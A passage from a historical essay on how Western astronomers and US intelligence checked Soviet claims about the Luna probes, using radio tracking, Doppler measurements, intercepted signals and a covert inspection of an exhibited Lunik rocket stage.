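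Beresford discussed the matter with the agency again the next day. On 27 May White, chief of the CIA's guided missiles division, sent the agency's lawyers a two-page statement for the committee, which the CIA was still withholding in 2014. The subject was now the Soviet flight of 2 January, so Beresford had probably either changed the request or added a second one. White finished the statement one day before the subcommittee was due to begin work, and its members may have had the CIA's opinion when they questioned witnesses in public.

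The closed briefing followed on 5 June. The CIA's *Briefing of House Science and Astronautics Committee* (1959) lists six members present, including Brooks but not Anfuso. Before they met, someone searched the room for listening devices. The session lasted about two hours, and nobody made a transcript. Beresford was to write a summary instead, subject to the CIA's approval.

Representative Edgar Chenoweth of Colorado asked several times which country was ahead in which fields. Dr Scoville, the CIA's main speaker, indicated that the agency had reliable intelligence on some of this but was not satisfied with what it had on the rest. The published copy omits part of his answer.

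Representative B. F. Sisk of California asked how fast the lunar rocket was travelling when it left the Earth and when it passed the Moon. This was a good question, because the Earth's gravity slows a coasting rocket by a calculable amount, so each speed can be used to check the other. A rocket that leaves at about 11.2 kilometres per second reaches the Moon's distance at roughly 2.4 kilometres per second. If it leaves 0.1 kilometres per second faster, it arrives more than 0.4 kilometres per second faster. A fairly rough measurement near the Moon would therefore have tested Moscow's figure for the launch speed quite closely. The CIA's representatives promised to send Sisk the speeds.

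Scoville also described a recent Soviet ICBM test, the longest-range one so far, which was direct evidence against Mallan's claim about missiles. Warner thought the test important enough to recommend that the CIA's director write to three other congressional committees about it. The public did not learn of the test from the briefing.

American newspaper readers therefore had two kinds of assurance from people who worked in or for the government. On Luna 1, Pickering had put his name to a statement about a particular station on a particular day. Nobody could repeat the observation once the probe had fallen silent, but any of Goldstone's engineers could have contradicted him. On Soviet missiles, readers had to rely on officials who did not reveal how they knew.

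### Weighing a silence against a signal

Jodrell Bank's failure to pick up a signal was evidence that the probe wasn't real, while Goldstone's detection of one was evidence that it was. One way to combine the two results is to compare how likely each would be with a real probe and with no probe. The percentages here are made up for illustration.

Suppose that Jodrell Bank had a 40 per cent chance of missing a real probe and was certain to hear nothing if there was no probe. Suppose also that Goldstone had a 50 per cent chance of receiving and reporting a signal from a real probe, and a 1 per cent chance of reporting a signal if there was no probe, through an error, a faked transmission or a false statement.

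| Result | Chance if the probe was real | Chance if there was no probe | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jodrell Bank hears nothing | 40% | 100% | 0.4 |
| Goldstone reports a signal | 50% | 1% | 50 |
| Both | 20% | 1% | 20 |

The silence alone favours a hoax by 2.5 to 1, but the signal favours a real probe by 50 to 1. Combined, they favour a real probe by 20 to 1 (0.4 × 50).

The multiplication assumes that the two results are independent once we have settled whether the probe was real. If it was real, Jodrell Bank's failure to hear it must not change Goldstone's chance of hearing it, and this may not be true. If Jodrell Bank heard nothing because the probe's transmitter was failing, Goldstone was likely to hear nothing as well. If that lowered Goldstone's chance from 50 to 20 per cent, the combined figure would fall to 8 to 1. But the probe may have been saving its battery overnight to transmit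 the next day. That could have raised Goldstone's chance to, say, 60 per cent, and the combined figure would be 24 to 1. If there was no probe, the assumption causes no difficulty, because Jodrell Bank would have heard nothing in any case.

The result depends most on the 1 per cent chance that Goldstone would report a signal if there were no probe. A reader who put that chance at 5 per cent would get only 4 to 1. Technical details of the reception would have helped such a reader far more than another assurance that Pickering was certain.

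How sure someone should be also depends on what they believed beforehand. If the evidence favoured a real flight by 20 to 1, a person who had thought the flight as likely as not would become about 95 per cent sure that it was real. Someone who had given it only a 1 per cent chance would reach about 17 per cent, and could still call it a probable hoax without any error in arithmetic. Mallan went on to dispute later Soviet flights, and *Analysis of Possible Lunik III Picture Hoax* (Davies 1960) examined one of those charges for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute.

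### Where Mallan was wrong, and where he was not

The silence at Jodrell Bank was a fair reason for doubt. Assuming the same made-up 40 per cent chance of missing a real probe, the silence should have lowered an undecided person's belief in the flight from 50 per cent to about 29 per cent. Mallan went much further and declared that the probe did not exist. To get from even odds to 99 per cent certainty of a hoax, he would have needed the chance of missing a real probe to be only about 1 per cent. The telescope's great sensitivity may have made that seem plausible, but Mallan had no way of knowing how often the probe's transmitter was on.

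He was also wrong about how many people had listened. Very few Western stations could have heard a probe near the Moon on 183.6 MHz, and Goldstone was one of them. To support his claim that no Westerner heard the signal, he needed to check those stations, and he evidently did not have Goldstone's result.

His interviews misled him in much the same way. Before his trip he had heard of a plan to send a spacecraft around the Moon and back, but his hosts told him it was just a theory. According to Fourmilab, Luna 3 flew that kind of mission in October 1959. Soviet scientists also told Lovell in August 1958 that they had no immediate intention of launching a lunar rocket, and he told Fairley that he had found them genuine. The first attempt, which failed, came the following month. The scientists may have been hiding the programme or may not have known about it, so their denials were weak evidence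 about a secret rocket project.

Some of Mallan's other doubts were reasonable. He was right that the Soviet press announced things nobody had built. He also recognised that the "ICBM" in Moscow's 1957 Red Square parade was a medium-range weapon closer to the German V-2, when well-known Western experts had accepted the Soviet description. According to Fourmilab, his book estimated that the Soviets had about half a dozen ICBMs, which was almost exactly right at a time when the CIA was talking about hundreds. This does not fit well with his statement in *True* that they had none, but both figures were much closer to the truth than the CIA's.

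Mallan was wrong that the Soviets could not build such a missile. They had tested one, the R-7, in 1957, and the rockets that launched the Luna probes were R-7s with an extra stage. Pickering's evidence therefore counted against both of Mallan's main claims, since the rocket needed for the flight could also have reached the United States. The evidence did not show how many of those rockets the Soviets had ready to fire.

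## Luna 2, Luna 3 and Luna 9: tracking with and without Soviet help

Luna 2 lifted off at 06:39 UT on Saturday 12 September 1959, less than four months after the House hearings ended. It was almost the same machine as Luna 1, but this time Moscow announced at the start that the rocket would reach the Moon on Sunday evening. Moscow also sent Jodrell Bank the information needed to track the probe.

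Jodrell Bank nearly missed the chance to track Luna 2. NASA sent a telex at 14:00 UT asking what the observatory knew about the launch, but the office was empty and Lovell was at a cricket match. According to Grahn, Lovell had received so little Soviet help with Luna 1 that he was reluctant to spend more telescope time on another Moon probe. When he called in that evening, a long message from Moscow was coming out of the telex machine.

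Grahn found the original printout in the archive. Moscow had sent it at 14:46 UT, eight hours after the launch, and it listed where to point the telescope. Lovell remembered that Moscow also gave him the transmitter frequencies and the expected time of impact, 10 pm in Britain (21:00 UT) on Sunday. He and his colleague John Davies pointed the telescope as directed and heard the probe straight away.

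### Testing the Soviet directions

Six months after telling Fairley of his doubts about Luna 1, Lovell used Soviet instructions to find Luna 2. A sceptic might have objected that he was checking only what the Soviets wanted him to check.

But the instructions could not have produced a signal. With false directions, as with false frequencies, the telescope would almost certainly have detected nothing, because its beam at 183.6 MHz covers about one part in 12,000 of the sky above the horizon.

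The astronomers could also measure how accurate the Soviet directions were. On 7 October, while following Luna 3, they told NASA that the probe was 1 to 1.5 degrees higher than Moscow had predicted, an error they could not have discovered by repeating Moscow's figures. The edge of the telescope's beam is 0.75 degrees from its centre, so they had presumably moved the telescope away from the Soviet position to find the strongest signal.

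Lovell told Web of Stories that, about 30 years later, a scientist responsible for the probe said the Soviets had relied on Jodrell Bank because they had "no means of tracking it". This is hard to reconcile with *Pravda*'s account of 21 September 1959, which JPRS, a US government service, translated in *First Flight to the Moon* (1960). According to *Pravda*, Soviet stations measured the rocket's distance, direction and speed, and within the first hour computers had used these measurements to predict its path and work out directions for Soviet and foreign stations. *Pravda* had every reason to flatter Soviet engineers, but the directions that reached Jodrell Bank were good enough to find the probe. The scientist may have meant only that Soviet stations could not follow it well near the Moon.

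### The last hour of Luna 2

On Sunday, Moscow sent directions for 17:00 to 21:00 UT. The signal stopped at 21:02:23. *Pravda* later gave the impact time as 21:02:24, but Lovell had already announced his time, so the close agreement does not independently confirm either figure.

A transmitter that goes silent near the Moon at about the expected time has probably hit it. But Dutch (2023) points out other possible explanations in *Luna 2 Becomes the First Human-Made Object to Impact on the Moon*. The probe could have missed, and its transmitter could have failed or been off by design. It could also have passed behind the Moon, though the astronomers should then have heard it again. If silence were the only evidence, a timer that switched off the transmitter would have been enough to fake an impact.

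John Davies suggested measuring the Doppler shift as well. He and Lovell used the signal at 19.992 MHz, whose received frequency changes by about 67 Hz for each kilometre per second of speed towards or away from the listener. The shift at 183.6 MHz would have been nine times as large, but the receiver for that frequency had no crystal to keep it steady, so its drift changed the pitch of the recorded signal.

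A probe slows down as it coasts away from the Earth, until the Moon's gravity speeds it up again. According to the Soviet account, Luna 2 slowed to about 2 kilometres per second and hit the Moon at 3.3. The figures in the table are calculated backwards from that impact speed, using the known strength of the Moon's gravity, and assume that the probe fell in a straight line away from the Earth. Luna 2 hit somewhat off the centre of the Moon's face, so the real changes in frequency were probably a little smaller.

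| Minutes before impact | Height above the Moon | Speed towards the Moon | Fall in frequency over the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 9,600 km | 2.47 km/s | 0 |
| 30 | 5,000 km | 2.59 km/s | 8 Hz |
| 10 | 1,800 km | 2.83 km/s | 24 Hz |
| 5 | 900 km | 2.99 km/s | 34 Hz |
| 0 | 0 | 3.30 km/s | 55 Hz |

More than half of the hour's change in the shift comes in the last ten minutes. This fits Lovell's memory that the shift began to change dramatically just before 10 pm and the signal stopped a few minutes after 10.

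If the probe had passed 6,000 kilometres above the surface, as Luna 1 did, the Moon's gravity would never have changed the frequency by more than about 0.3 Hz a minute, compared with over 6 Hz a minute just before an impact. The Earth's rotation adds less than 0.1 Hz a minute, too little to confuse the two.

A total change of 55 Hz is less than three parts in a million of the transmitted frequency, and a transmitter could drift that far by itself. But it would be a remarkable coincidence if the drift steadily steepened until the signal stopped, two minutes after the time Moscow had given the day before.

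Mallan was still not convinced. John Davies replied on 15 September that the position of the signals had not matched the Moon's until the end of the period, and that the "Doppler record proves that rocket did hit the Moon".

His point about position rules out a signal bounced off the Moon, which would have come from the Moon's direction all evening. The probe was heading for where the Moon would be at impact. Four hours earlier, the Moon was still about two degrees short of that place. The telescope could separate the two positions at 183.6 MHz, but not at 19.992 MHz, where its beam is about 14 degrees wide. The astronomers therefore got their evidence of direction at 183.6 MHz and their evidence of speed at 19.992 MHz.

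To fake both, someone would have had to send a transmitter close to the Moon and then lower its frequency along the right curve before switching it off. That would have required most of the ability that those alleging a hoax said the Soviets lacked. Davies's word "proves" is only slightly too strong.

The impact was also evidence of how accurate Soviet guidance was. Lovell recalled messages from people in America who insisted that the Soviets could not steer a rocket so well. *Pravda* reported that an error of one metre per second in the launch speed would move the point of impact by 250 kilometres, and an error of one-sixtieth of a degree in direction would move it by 200. Western engineers could do these sums themselves, and they knew that the Moon's radius is about 1,740 kilometres. Once they accepted the impact, they also had to accept that the Soviets had controlled a rocket's speed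 to within a few metres per second at least once.

Moscow had named Luna 2's target a day in advance, so its purpose was much clearer than Luna 1's had been. According to Fourmilab, the success of this nearly identical probe made it obvious that Luna 1 had also been meant to hit the Moon.

The West still had only the Soviet Union's word for other parts of the claim, including the 390.2-kilogram weight of the instruments and the three pendants with the Soviet emblem that the rocket carried. Soviet engineers placed the impact about 800 kilometres from the centre of the Moon's visible face, near the crater Archimedes. Lovell remembered calculating a rough area for it, but his telescope's beam was three times as wide as the Moon and could not have confirmed the spot.

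The timing suited the Soviet government well. The Canberra Times' *Times Past* notes that the news came less than 48 hours before the premier, Nikita Khrushchev, was due in Washington. The timing might have made a sceptic more suspicious of the announcement, but it did not affect the frequency measurements made in England.

### Luna 3 and the far side of the Moon

The Soviet Union launched Luna 3 three weeks later, on 4 October, on a path around the Moon and back towards the Earth. Moscow again sent pointing data, and it also announced when the probe would transmit, which Jodrell Bank had not known in January. The transmitters were due to operate from 10:00 to 12:00 UT on the first day, but Jodrell Bank heard the probe from 12:06 to 12:20. A British newsreel, Movietone's *Moon Rocket* (1959), reported that American stations had listened without success.

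Jodrell Bank followed the probe on several more days. On 6 October, when Luna 3 passed 7,884 kilometres from the Moon's centre, the astronomers lost its signal for nearly four minutes. Grahn wonders whether the edge of the Moon had briefly hidden the probe. The cause is unresolved, but the flight was well confirmed. The observatory reported its results to NASA every day and also passed on the Soviet pointing data.

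But the main Soviet claim was that Luna 3 had photographed the far side of the Moon, which nobody can see from the Earth. The cameras took 29 pictures in 40 minutes on 7 October. The probe developed the film on board, scanned each picture with a beam of light in up to 1,000 lines, and sent the brightness of each point by radio. According to On This Date in Photography's *October 7* (2017), several attempts to send the pictures failed before Soviet stations received them on 18 October. Moscow released them on the 26th. *The Sky at Night* (2012) recounts that they reached London a few seconds before a BBC astronomy programme went on air, and that the programme showed them at once.

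Luna 3's pictures included a strip of the Moon, 60 degrees wide, that is visible from the Earth and has features viewers could recognise. Whitaker (1962), in *Evaluation of the Russian Photographs of the Moon's Far Side*, used this strip to check the quality of the pictures. He used special apparatus to project photographs taken from the Earth so that they showed how the strip would have looked from Luna 3.

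This test might have exposed a crude forgery, but a skilled forger could have passed it by using the same kind of projection to draw the familiar part correctly and inventing the rest. Soviet staff had assembled the first prints in a hurry and retouched them, and Whitaker writes that their poor quality led people to doubt that they were authentic.

The experts who commented in public seem to have had few such doubts. The Harvard Crimson's *Menzel Disputes Theory of Soviet Astronomers* (1959) reports that the Harvard astronomer Donald Menzel contradicted a Soviet theory that the far side was smoother than the near side. He treated the photograph as real, but blamed the smooth appearance on its lack of fine detail and thought the far side was "rougher, if anything".

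Mallan claimed in *Popular Photography* that the pictures were a hoax. Merton Davies (not the Davies at Jodrell Bank) examined the article in his 1960 paper for RAND. RAND's summary describes Mallan's article as "purporting to show" a hoax, which suggests that Davies did not accept the claim.

He was well qualified to judge. Augenstein and Murray (2004), in *Mert Davies*, recall that in 1954 and 1955 he wrote two reports on simulated television pictures from satellites, which raised many of the same questions as pictures scanned and sent by radio from space. He was also RAND's adviser to Air Force intelligence in Washington from 1959 to 1962. His reply did not end the argument, and National Review was still discussing Mallan's charge more than five years later in *The "Say-It-Isn't-So!" Syndrome* (1966).

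### One poor recording

American intelligence analysts had an unreleased recording. In January 1961, JPL's director, William Pickering, asked Lovell whether Jodrell Bank had recorded the pictures from Luna 3. Lovell replied that it had many tapes and would copy them for him. Grahn thinks the CIA probably analysed these copies.

Henry Plaster reported the result in a secret 1964 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. The government declassified the article 30 years later, and Grahn quotes it at length. Plaster wrote that the pictures were confirmed from a single, poorly recorded signal, which Jodrell Bank had received between 14:10 and 14:45 UT on 7 October. He blamed graduate students for setting the receiver's bandwidth too narrow. A narrow band lets in less noise, which helps with a faint signal. But fine detail in a picture makes the signal change quickly and spreads it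 over a wider band, so the narrow setting had cut off much of the picture.

From what remained, analysts could judge only that the image was "more likely of a test pattern than of the moon". But the signal's bandwidth matched the Soviet description of the equipment, and Plaster wrote that one could therefore conclude "on the basis of technical extrapolation" that the published photographs were authentic.

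This argument was weak because a Soviet team that planned to forge the photographs could have sent a test pattern just as easily. The recording was some evidence that Luna 3 carried equipment for sending pictures, but it did little to show that the photographs were real.

Grahn even doubts that Jodrell Bank recorded a picture transmission on 7 October. The astronomers' report to NASA describes a steady signal on 183.6 MHz until 14:12 and "bleeps" afterwards, which does not sound like a picture arriving line by line. He thinks all the evidence points to 18 October as the date of the real transmission. He accepts that the probe may have sent a test pattern from near the Moon, since a Soviet book on the flight mentions one, but he is not sure it did so on the 7th.

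Grahn's doubts seem well founded, because the report dates from the day itself, while Plaster wrote five years later. If Grahn is right, the United States had independent measurements of the flight but none of the far-side photographs it produced.

Foreign astronomers got better evidence at the end of 1960, when the Soviet Academy of Sciences published a book with selected original negatives printed at several levels of contrast. Whitaker found many mistakes in the map that Soviet astronomers had drawn from the photographs, but he treated the photographs themselves as genuine. Other spacecraft eventually photographed the same regions, and On This Date in Photography points to an Apollo 16 picture that matches the Luna 3 view.

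### Luna 9 and the borrowed picture machine

Soviet engineers next tried to land a probe gently enough for it to keep working. Luna 4, the first of these probes to set out for the Moon, left in April 1963. Moscow did not ask Jodrell Bank to track it, but Grahn explains in the second part of his history that Soviet media still published its frequency and a position, which amounted to an invitation to listen. The launch announcements for later probes, including Luna 9, also gave a position.

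Jodrell Bank's astronomers sometimes misinterpreted these flights. In October 1965, they concluded that Luna 7 had fired its braking rocket for six minutes before it reached the Moon, but the rocket had never fired. Their interpretation of Luna 2 had been more reliable because they knew in advance how the Moon's gravity should change the frequency of its signal and did not have to guess what an unfamiliar engine was doing.

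Luna 9 landed at 18:45 UT on 3 February 1966. The signal stopped, and Lovell recalled in *The first picture of the surface of the Moon* that he told John Davies the probe had failed. A few minutes later a new signal began, and after another ten minutes it changed character. Someone in the room realised that it was facsimile, the system newspapers used to send photographs by telephone or radio. Lovell credited Davies, but the observatory's public affairs officer, Reginald Lascelles, told Grahn that he himself had recognised the sound from his earlier work for newspapers.

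A facsimile transmitter scans a picture in narrow lines and turns the brightness of each point into the pitch of a tone. The receiving machine turns the pitch back into light and dark marks on paper. The international standard for the range between white and black was 1.5 to 2.3 kHz. Luna 9 used 1.2 to 2.0 kHz, a range of the same width. Lovell's staff borrowed a machine from the *Daily Express* in Manchester, connected it to their radio receiver, and watched a picture of the Moon's surface appear.

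The newspaper printed the picture on its front page on 5 February (Roberts 2017, *Exhibit / July 19, 2017*). According to Time's *Space Tracking*, Jodrell Bank released the pictures 24 hours before the Russians did.

The picture had the wrong proportions. Luna 9 scanned the landscape in vertical strips, with 500 points in each strip and 6,000 strips in a full circle. The borrowed machine was built for a different ratio of height to width, so it squeezed the scene sideways. Lovell's correspondence gives the factor sometimes as 2 and sometimes as 2.5, which would make a slope of 20 degrees look like one of 36 to 42 degrees. Lovell recalled that General Blagonravov, whom he described as in charge on the Soviet side, told him that the rocks were really rounded, while the British prints showed sharp peaks.

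Lovell also recalled, wrongly, that this was the only reprimand he ever received from the Soviets. Grahn found a letter of 26 February in which the Soviet Academy of Sciences complained about the "hurried publication" of the pictures. Lovell argued in his defence that the pictures were of great general interest and still gave a correct impression of the surface.

*Luna 9* reports the BBC's speculation that the designers chose a standard picture format so that Jodrell Bank could receive it. This seems unlikely, because the tones and proportions both differed from the standard, and it would be odd for the Academy to complain about a publication that its own engineers had arranged. The designers may simply have used a familiar and reliable method.

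The Anti-Communist League of America still wanted proof. In March, it asked Jodrell Bank for information about the probe's descent, and the observatory sent a copy of the article that its astronomers had just published in *Nature*. Readers of the article could examine the measurements for themselves, which was never possible with Goldstone's reception of Luna 1.

### Comparing the three flights

The table sets out how well Jodrell Bank could confirm each claim at the time.

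| | Luna 2 | Luna 3 | Luna 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main claim | hit the Moon | photographed the far side | landed and photographed the surface |
| Soviet help | frequencies, directions, impact time | frequencies, directions, transmission times | a position in the launch announcement |
| Best outside evidence | Doppler record of the fall | tracking of the flight, and one doubtful recording | pictures printed from the signal |
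| Confirmation of the main claim | strong | very weak | strong |
| Still on Moscow's word | weight, pendants, exact point of impact | what the far side looked like | correct proportions of the pictures |

Luna 9 provides the strongest confirmation of the three. Jodrell Bank printed its pictures before Moscow had released any, so nobody in Moscow could have retouched them. Even if the probe had carried prepared photographs, it would still have had to land on the Moon and keep its transmitter working. Other stations could have recorded the signal too. *U.S. Intelligence and the Soviet Space Program* (Richelson, 2015) lists Luna 9 among the targets of an American antenna in Ethiopia, though the antenna's work was secret.

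The evidence for Luna 2 is nearly as good, but it requires more trust in the astronomers, because a newspaper reader could not judge a record of changing frequency as easily as a photograph.

Soviet help made little difference to this ranking. Jodrell Bank had the most help with Luna 3, yet its evidence for the photographs was the weakest. With that help, the astronomers knew where and when to find the probe, which was enough to confirm the flight. To confirm the photographs, they needed a good recording of the picture signal, which required a receiver with enough bandwidth. They got such a recording from Luna 9 with much less help, partly because its signal was so close to one that newspapers already used.

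Soviet engineers took care to prevent this from happening again. When Luna 12 photographed the Moon from orbit later in 1966, they sent pictures freely for the three hours when the probe was in view of their station in Crimea but not of Jodrell Bank. After that they kept switching between two widely separated radio bands. One of the engineers later recalled that Jodrell Bank needed about a day to switch its equipment between bands, and that the Soviet team finished sending the pictures in about the same time.

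## What American listeners could not learn by radio

American intelligence had more stations and better equipment than Jodrell Bank, yet it spent 21 years looking for one Soviet signal and may have missed three failed Moon launches. Some of its best information about Luna 1's rocket came from officers who climbed inside one of the upper stages while it was on tour.

### The launches before Luna 1

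Korolev's lunar plans, submitted in December 1957, called for the first mission to hit the Moon. According to Drew Ex Machina, Luna 1 carried two spheres made of small medallions with the Soviet coat of arms, designed to shatter on impact and scatter over the surface. They would have been no use on a flight past the Moon. A programming mistake made the last stage slightly too fast and the probe missed the Moon, but the Soviet press called the mission a complete success.

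It was the fourth attempt, and Moscow had announced none of the others.

| Launch (UT) | Time until failure | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 23 September 1958 | 93 seconds | vibration broke the boosters loose |
| 11 October 1958 | 104 seconds | the same vibration |
| 4 December 1958 | 245 seconds | a turbopump failed and the main engine stopped |

Only the Soviet side knew that the October launch was a race. NASA's Pioneer 1 had left Florida 14 hours earlier, and Korolev's team heard the news while preparing their own rocket. Their probe would have taken a faster path and arrived several hours before Pioneer 1. The launch failed, and engineers found that the new third stage had raised the rocket's centre of gravity and brought back a vibration they thought they had fixed.

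### What American intelligence knew

It is not clear whether American intelligence detected any of these failures at the time. The first two would have been very hard to detect by radio or radar. Both work in nearly straight lines at the frequencies that matter here, so a distant station cannot pick up a rocket until it has climbed above the horizon:

minimum height ≈ distance² ÷ (2 × Earth's radius)

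The foreign territory nearest to Tyuratam is in north-eastern Iran, almost 1,000 kilometres away. A rocket at an altitude of less than about 75 kilometres would have been below the horizon for a station there. The September and October rockets broke up before they were due to drop their boosters, probably below 50 kilometres. The December rocket climbed much higher and may have risen above the horizon.

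The CIA's *The Soviet Space Research Program* (1960), which used information from all sources up to 1 December 1959, lists only the three announced Luniks as Soviet space probes. Yet it includes other launches that the Soviets had not announced. It lists 12 research rockets that radar had tracked to great heights from another Soviet range, and Moscow had announced only five of those. The analysts therefore probably did not know about the failed Moon shots, although the information could have been too secret for this report or may have gone into another volume in the series.

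American intelligence certainly knew about some later failures, such as the two Mars rockets lost in 1960. Richelson describes a memo of 5 September 1962 from the CIA's acting director to President Kennedy, detailing failed Soviet launches towards Mars and Venus. NASA was to use the information "obliquely". The CIA worried that publishing it would lead reporters to ask what else the United States knew about Soviet activities.

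American knowledge was much more detailed by the end of the decade. *Monitoring the Soviet space program* (Pesavento, 2012) quotes a memo in which Henry Kissinger told President Nixon, during the Apollo 11 mission in July 1969, that Luna 15's signals had stopped just before touchdown and that attempts to reactivate the probe had failed. When Luna 18 crashed in 1971, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign signals, worked out that it had hit the Moon about six seconds after its engine fired for the second time. Soviet media usually released almost nothing after such a failure.

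Until the Soviet Union fell, the public had only rumours about the 1958 launches.

### How far the boasts were true

The CIA's Foreign Broadcast Information Service also monitored Soviet broadcasts. Its *Soviet Outer-Space Projects and Programing* (1959) judged that Soviet boasts and predictions about space were "relatively free of exaggeration and misrepresentation", and that this restraint had made Soviet media more believable.

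Soviet media mentioned some space missions before launch. *Pravda* wrote on 17 September 1957 that satellites were being made ready, and Sputnik followed on 4 October. On 23 September 1959 a Moscow radio talk described a rocket that would fly around the Moon and photograph it, 11 days before Luna 3 was launched.

Other predictions turned out to be less accurate, though the analysts could not have known this in December 1959. A Soviet mathematician had just said that a soft landing on the Moon would come "quite soon", but the first one came in 1966. Soviet spokesmen still described human space flight as fairly distant, yet Yuri Gagarin flew 16 months after the CIA's report.

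The study supports the view that Moscow's statements were mostly accurate. It provides no evidence about what Moscow left out, because the analysts compared those statements with known events and did not try to count unannounced failures. They also noted that Soviet media had never given a launch date in advance. A failed launch could not disprove a prediction with no date, so this practice partly explains the record of accuracy.

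James Burke, the JPL engineer who called Luna 1 a watershed, is a better source on what the Soviets left out. He began working with the CIA in 1963 and could compare Soviet announcements with intercepted signals. In a 1978 article in the CIA's then-secret journal *Studies in Intelligence*, he described a consistent pattern of "lack of candor about failures" and "accurate but incomplete information about successes". Outright lies seemed to be rare. He was judging nearly two decades of deep-space flights, and by then the United States knew about many of the failures independently.

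### The missing signal

Burke's article was about a radio link that American stations had never managed to intercept. The table shows that they knew the other links well.

| Wavelength | Frequency | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 m | 183.6 MHz | data from lunar probes |
| 32 cm | 922.76 and 928.4 MHz | lunar and planetary data, and some pictures |
| 8 cm | 3,691 or 3,713.6 MHz | radio experiments in space and near planets |
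| about 5 cm | unknown | pictures and scientific data from planetary orbit |

The first clue to a fourth wavelength came in 1962, when Soviet officials said that the probe Mars 1 was transmitting at four wavelengths. The Americans later found the other three, so they took the fourth seriously. In 1971 *Pravda* reported that probes orbiting Mars sent large amounts of data, including television pictures, over a broad-band channel at centimetre wavelengths.

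The pictures were even better evidence. The Soviet Union published photographs of Mars that matched data from American spacecraft, so they were clearly genuine, and the probes must have been sending them to Earth somehow.

American specialists also examined Soviet spacecraft at exhibitions. At Montreal in 1967 they measured a waveguide, a metal pipe that carries radio waves, on what was said to be the probe Zond 3. The pipe's dimensions suited a 5-centimetre signal. The equipment on other exhibits did not always match, and the Americans sometimes suspected deception. They eventually decided that the exhibitors had assembled the spacecraft from spare parts, some of them outdated. A convincing example, with consistent antennas and waveguides, appeared in Los Angeles in 1977.

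In 1973 NASA offered to test a new 8,400 MHz receiver on signals from Soviet Mars probes. Academician Boris Petrov declined, but gave another clue by adding that the Soviet frequency was more than 2,000 MHz lower. This put it below 6,400 MHz, which was again consistent with a wavelength of about 5 centimetres.

To find the signal, a station had to listen on the right frequency, point in the right direction at the right time, and be in the right part of the world. Smithsonian magazine's *How One Planetary Scientist Became a Cold War Spy For the CIA* explains that Soviet controllers contacted their probes only from Soviet territory. The Americans therefore needed an antenna at about the same longitude as the Soviet station in Crimea. They built one called STONEHOUSE near Asmara, then in Ethiopia, and operated it from 1965 to 1975.

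At a wavelength of 5 centimetres, STONEHOUSE's 26-metre dish had a beam about 0.13 degrees wide, a quarter of the Moon's apparent width. The Americans worked out each probe's path soon after launch, using radar in Turkey and sometimes other instruments in Iran and California. To find out when a probe would transmit, they listened for the commands sent to it from Crimea. According to The Space Review's *Stealing secrets from the ether*, a station in Turkey intercepted these commands.

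The frequency was much harder to find. If Soviet officials had rounded the wavelength to the nearest centimetre, "5 centimetres" could have meant any frequency between about 5,450 and 6,660 MHz. That range is 12,000 times as wide as the uncertainty in Luna 1's published frequency. Searching the whole range with Jodrell Bank's 5 kHz receiver, at ten seconds per setting, would take 28 days, but Soviet planetary probes typically transmitted for only an hour or two at a time. A wider receiver bandwidth would speed up the search but might drown the signal in noise.

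The Americans therefore began with 5,670 to 5,725 MHz, the nearest band that international agreements set aside for deep space. STONEHOUSE searched it during the Mars flights of 1973 and found nothing. The analysts later realised they had not covered the whole band at full sensitivity while the signal was on. Political unrest had closed the station by the time two probes reached Venus in 1975, so the CIA arranged to use a former NASA station instead. This search was more thorough but also failed.

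Burke was too confident that the Soviets had kept the link private on purpose. Moscow had published the approximate wavelength and displayed some of the hardware, and a faint signal with short transmissions and an unknown exact frequency would have been hard to find even if nobody had tried to hide it.

The search finally succeeded on 9 November 1983, when two Soviet spacecraft orbiting Venus began transmitting at 5 centimetres. Richelson reports that the Americans used a van equipped for the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, which could monitor 64,000 radio channels at once. If those channels were spread across the band that STONEHOUSE had searched, each would have been less than 1 kHz wide. The Space Review places the NSA's equipment at Jodrell Bank. A message beginning "We have it" reached the American operations centre shortly after midnight.

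### A night with a Lunik

American intelligence got its closest look at a spacecraft through an industrial exhibition that toured several countries around 1959. *The Kidnapping of the Lunik* (Finer, 1967), another secret CIA article, describes how a large crate arrived late at one of the stops. It contained the last stage of a Lunik rocket, freshly painted and with windows cut in its nose. Some American analysts thought the Soviets might have sent a real one, though most people would have assumed it was a model.

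After the show closed there, intelligence officers had about 24 hours alone with the exhibit. They found that it was a real production stage with its engine and most of its electronics removed. They measured it but did not copy enough of the factory markings to identify its manufacturer.

They got a second chance in another city. CIA officers arranged for the Lunik to leave the exhibition grounds last, then stopped the truck on its way to the railway yard and put the driver in a hotel for the night. Finer and three other specialists started work on the Lunik in a rented salvage yard at about 7:30 pm. They entered through the roof of the crate, undid some 130 bolts at the rear and took off their shoes before climbing into the nose. They had to cut a sealed wire to reach the instrument container, and the local CIA station duplicated the Soviet seal before morning. They finished at 4 am. A Soviet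 official checked the crate at the railway yard three hours later and noticed nothing.

From the markings, they identified the probable manufacturer, three suppliers of electrical parts and the system used to number the components. They also learned that this was the fifth stage of its kind. Moscow had announced only three Lunik flights by the end of 1959, so at least one of the first four stages was not used in an announced flight. That stage could have been a test model that never left the ground, and Finer does not treat the number as evidence of a secret launch.

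The measurements were probably more useful for judging Soviet rockets. The CIA analysts had details of the stage from a "completely reliable source", probably the first examination. The upper tank held 150 cubic feet (4.25 cubic metres) and the lower tank 93 (2.63 cubic metres). From the ratio between them, the analysts concluded that the stage burned kerosene with liquid oxygen. Anyone can repeat the calculation using the usual densities:

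- liquid oxygen: 4.25 m³ × 1.14 tonnes per m³ = 4.8 tonnes
- kerosene: 2.63 m³ × 0.81 tonnes per m³ = 2.1 tonnes

The CIA estimated the total at 15,000 pounds, or 6.8 tonnes, and Drew Ex Machina gives the true figure as 6.93 tonnes. The analysts then worked out that the complete rocket weighed about 500,000 pounds at launch and could put a satellite of 5,000 to 10,000 pounds into low orbit.

The Americans could not have learned any of this by tracking Luna 1. The stage's path did not depend on its weight, and the Soviets had no reason to make it transmit the size of its tanks or the name of the factory. But the Americans could not tell from the exhibit whether any such stage had flown to the Moon. Because the electronics had been removed, they also could not use it to confirm the weight of Luna 1's instruments.

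### The limits of listening

A radio station can detect only what a spacecraft transmits, and only while the spacecraft is above the horizon and someone is listening on the right frequency. Even then, the station's staff may have to guess what the controllers intended. When Luna 6 missed the Moon by 100,000 miles in 1965, Burke and his colleagues concluded that it had used up its landing fuel in what should have been a small course correction. They could explain the miss because they already knew the Soviets were trying to land.

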